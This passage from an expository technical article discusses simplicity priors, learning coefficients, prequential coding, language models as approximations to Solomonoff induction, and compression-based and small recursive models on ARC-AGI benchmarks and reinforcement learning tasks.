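The preference for simple functions has to be strong because there are so many complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, where $K$ is the complexity in bits, functions of 100 bits together get about 65,000 times as much probability as functions of 20 bits. The weakest preference among the networks was not enough, even though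 it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing a length limit. The team discarded every function above a chosen complexity and used 100 training examples. Errors on the remaining inputs were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. With a lower limit, the learners usually could not fit the examples. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's errors grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's errors hardly changed. A length limit can therefore make even random choice generalise if the target is simple and its approximate complexity is known.

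The simplest function that fits the training data may still be wrong. The strongly biased network most often learned a function that matched all 64 training answers but was simpler than the target.

Weakening the preference also increased errors on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The increase was smaller when the team corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which made the target more complex. They could not make the preference much stronger than usual, so their results do not show whether a stronger one would help. They also think the abilities of large models such as GPT-4 probably depend heavily on other biases, which come from the training method.

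For hard problems, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a preference against simple solutions. Nature took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, so a trivial solution probably does not exist. If a very simple system seems to succeed, even on held-out data, it has probably found a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. This is compatible with the results on small networks, because their training and test cases came from the same source, so shortcuts would work on both. Someone searching for an agent that can handle new environments cannot assume that shortcuts will keep working.

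### Counting parameter settings

Random parameters favour simple functions because more settings produce them. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this with the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the share of good settings shrinks as the required results get closer to the best.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b². Only about 0.008% of settings come within 1/10,000 of the minimum. If the excess is a²b² instead, a setting comes that close whenever either parameter is close enough to zero, and about 5.6% of settings do. Singling out these settings takes about 14 bits in the first model and 4 in the second. The learning coefficient, λ, is 1 in the first model and 1/2 in the second. When only one setting is best, as in the first model, λ is normally half the number of parameters. In neural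 networks, where many settings behave alike, it can be much smaller than that.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this measure with the universal prior. If a computable model meets certain conditions, they prove that

$$-\log M(X^n) \le n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

Here $X^n$ is the set of n independent data points, and $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss of the best setting. The number m corrects for the shape of the set of best settings, and is 1 in the first example and 2 in the second. The last term covers the description of the model and stays bounded as the data grow, apart from rare random fluctuations. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a million data points, the second term is about 10,000 bits if λ = 500 and about 1,000 bits if λ = 50.

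The proof constructs one program that imitates the model. The program tosses coins to choose a region of parameter settings, then prints a data point sampled from the probabilities at the centre of the region. It then tosses more coins to narrow the region, fast enough that the error in the logarithm of the t-th probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for any data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's average over all settings. M includes this program in its sum, which gives the bound.

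Because M sums over all the programs that fit the data, it favours a model with many parameter settings that fit well. Someone who compared only single programs, each with all its parameters written out, would miss this.

However, the theorem does not show that trained networks predict as M does. It gives only an upper limit on code length, and M may contain much shorter codes unrelated to the model. It also concerns an average over all settings, whereas training usually ends with a single one.

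### How a large model can have a short description

A language model is a network that gives probabilities for the next token, or piece of text. Storing a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits, which seems far from a short program, but the model can also be described another way. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a long text to a receiver who has the same training code, including the seed for the random initial parameters.

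1. Both start with the same untrained model.
2. The sender encodes the next token with the model's probabilities. A token of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.
3. The receiver decodes the token, and both train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way.
4. They repeat this for every token.

The sender never transmits a parameter, yet the receiver ends up with the whole trained model as well as the text. The total length is

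$$\mathrm{length}(\text{training code}) + \sum_t -\log_2 p_t(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_t$ is the model's prediction just before it trains on token t. Statisticians call this a prequential code.

Suppose the training code takes a million bits, the text has a trillion tokens, and the model needs 3 bits per token on average during training but only 2.8 at the end. The prequential code then takes 3 trillion bits plus a million. Sending the finished model first would take 1.6 trillion bits for the parameters and 2.8 trillion for the text, or 4.4 trillion in total. The 200 billion bit difference between 3 trillion and 2.8 trillion roughly measures what the model learned from the text, and it is an eighth of the size of the parameters.

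When a model predicts with an average over all parameter settings, its loss on the t-th prediction is about λ/t higher than that of the best setting, where λ is the learning coefficient. Over n predictions, this extra loss adds up to roughly λ log n.

A million-bit program can produce the model if it is given the training text, but without the text this method needs 3 trillion bits, because it has to produce the text as well. A search through programs in order of length would reach the training code long before it reached a program containing the trained model. The short program is therefore a learner, like Smith's program that matches its competitors by searching for them, and it becomes capable only after it receives the data.

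A short prequential code also means that the model predicted one particular text well, since it made each prediction before it trained on the answer. But other kinds of data may be much harder to predict.

### Language models and universal induction

Any predictor can serve as a compressor in this way. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress patches of photographs to 43% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16%. Both results beat standard image and audio formats, although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text. These percentages exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than most files people want to compress.

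Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim a much closer connection. They argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior, M, and that the model's predictions approximate his induction. They turn a text into a program with four parts: the trained model, the number of tokens to decode, a random seed for continuing the text, and the text compressed with the model's help. Since the model is fixed after training, they build it into the reference machine, so its parameters don't count toward the program's length. They then add up the weights of all such programs. A lower training loss shortens the compressed text and so raises this sum, which can never exceed M.

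The proof does not establish this. Sterkenburg's objection to approximations of M applies here too, since the same construction works even for a predictor that gives every token the same probability. A sum can also keep rising and stay below M without ever getting close to it. The code in the proof uses about two extra bits for every token, so after 100 tokens the sum is smaller than the model's probability for the text by a factor of around $2^{200}$, whereas M is never smaller than that probability by more than a fixed factor. Wan and Mei rescale the predictions, which hides the growing gap.

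They also tested a practical recommendation. When choosing worked examples for a prompt, they preferred those on which the model had little confidence in the right answer. This improved text classification compared with choosing high-confidence examples, especially for smaller models. But many theories of learning would predict that difficult examples are more informative, so the result does little to support this one.

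A more direct way to approximate M is to train a network on data generated by random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024 with several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in language models. A network that predicted such data as well as possible would reproduce a version of Solomonoff's mixture restricted to programs within the length and time limits used to generate the data. The 2024 results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies this way. The preference for short programs comes from the training data here, so success would not show that networks have this preference when they learn from ordinary text.

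A model can predict well without writing down a short program. In the KoLMogorov Test of 2025, as in SuperARC, it must write one explicitly. The model is given a sequence and has to produce the shortest program that prints it. Leading models of the time did badly. Training on artificial sequences helped with similar sequences but carried over poorly to real data. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

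### Puzzles with a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, gives a solver very little data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor.

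Description length guided early attempts to solve these puzzles. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle to the grids. In one puzzle, lengthening the model from 18 to 127 cut the total description length from 12,377 to 1,839, and the longer model explained the output grids completely. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) also uses MDL and adds to a description's length for every cell the description gets wrong.

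Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, train a small network instead of searching for a description. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. The goal is to find a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program feeds random numbers into the network, which turns them into probabilities for the colour of each cell. The program gets longer if it has to put information into the random numbers or correct the network's colours. Training reduces the total length added in these two ways. The program may print anything for the unknown answer, so that part needs no corrections, and the network fills it in using the patterns that compress the rest.

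In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. The network's input had 18 groups of numbers that could carry information, but after training only four did. Those four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table linking directions to colours, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some other runs, one of the four groups lost its information, and CompressARC then typically got the answer wrong.

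CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. This is good evidence that a system can find the right rule by compressing a few examples.

But CompressARC does not look for the shortest program in the strict sense, because the quantity it minimises leaves out the network's parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters would need 2.4 million bits, while eight grids of 30 × 30 cells in ten colours need only about 24,000. Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide, so that it would treat rotated, mirrored and recoloured puzzles alike. The image network differed in both design and training objective, so the comparison does not show how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression.

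*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. The model stores a provisional answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Training for ARC took about three days on four H100 processors. The table compares the model's published scores with those of other systems from 2025.

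| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | not reported |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, its predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

After training on only 1,000 puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87.4% of new difficult Sudokus, while a four-layer version using about the same amount of computation solved 79.5%. The two versions differed in little besides size, so this is closer to a direct test of whether smaller networks generalise better. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that overfitting explains the difference but has no theory to support this. The Sudoku version failed completely on large mazes, where a version with another type of layer solved 85%.

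The figure of 7 million parameters leaves out a large part of the ARC system. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by recolouring, rotating, flipping or shifting it, and gave each variant its own list of 512 trainable numbers. For 960 puzzles, that could add about 490 million numbers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that the model needs these lists. When they replaced each puzzle's label with a blank or random one, the score of a public version of the model fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each list may work like a small program for its puzzle, with the network as the interpreter, but they did not look inside the model to check.

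The same team found that the 40% score also depends on a vote among answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle. With a single attempt, the model solved 29.25% of the puzzles. Repeated revision added little, since the model already scored 38.25% after the first of its four cycles.

Later systems have far surpassed these results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition solved 91.25% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%, and all the winning programs can run offline. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation to each puzzle for the progress but does not give the programs' sizes or costs.

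The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to the complexity of a rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) suggests viewing a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. If both chains were programs for the same rule, Deep Think's was more than 1,400 times as long.

### Rewarding simple actions

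ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 require an answer but no sequence of actions in a changing environment. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested a preference for simplicity in agents that control simulated bodies. An agent's reward r for taking action a in situation s becomes

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha\big[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \phi(a\mid \text{recent actions})\big]$$

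where π is the agent's policy and φ predicts the action from the agent's recent actions alone. If the policy gives an action a probability of 1/2 and φ gives it 1/8, the agent loses about 0.14 with α = 0.1. It therefore earns more from rhythmic, repetitive movements than from equally successful movements without a pattern.

One version of the agent used a neural network for φ, trained along with the policy. Another replaced φ with LZ4, an ordinary compression program, and penalized the agent for the length that each new action added to the compressed record. The team trained both versions five times on each of eight tasks. The LZ4 version learned faster than standard agents on most tasks and at worst matched SAC, the usual method. The version with a learned φ did best on two tasks but got only about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 version on hopping, running and walking tasks. In one of its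 solutions, it walked by pushing mostly with the left leg.

The LZ4 version also earned the most reward at every level of observation noise. But noise reduced its average reward to 28% of its noise-free level, and SAC's to 30%, so most of its advantage came from already earning more without noise. Walking and running are repetitive, so these tasks favour the method.

A preference for compressible actions is also different from a preference for agents with short programs. A very long program can repeat two movements, while a very short one can take its actions from the digits of π. The experiments show that predictable behaviour can help an agent learn certain tasks, but they do not compare short and long programs that behave equally well.

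ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests agents more broadly by placing them in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the model's success is evidence for learning from large amounts of data and feedback, not for choosing the shortest agent that passes a test.

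The score also depends on the software that connects the model to the environment. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Elias Mercer reported in EconoTimes (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. This software is normally tiny compared with the model, so a ranking by program length would hardly distinguish between agents that use the same model with different connecting software.
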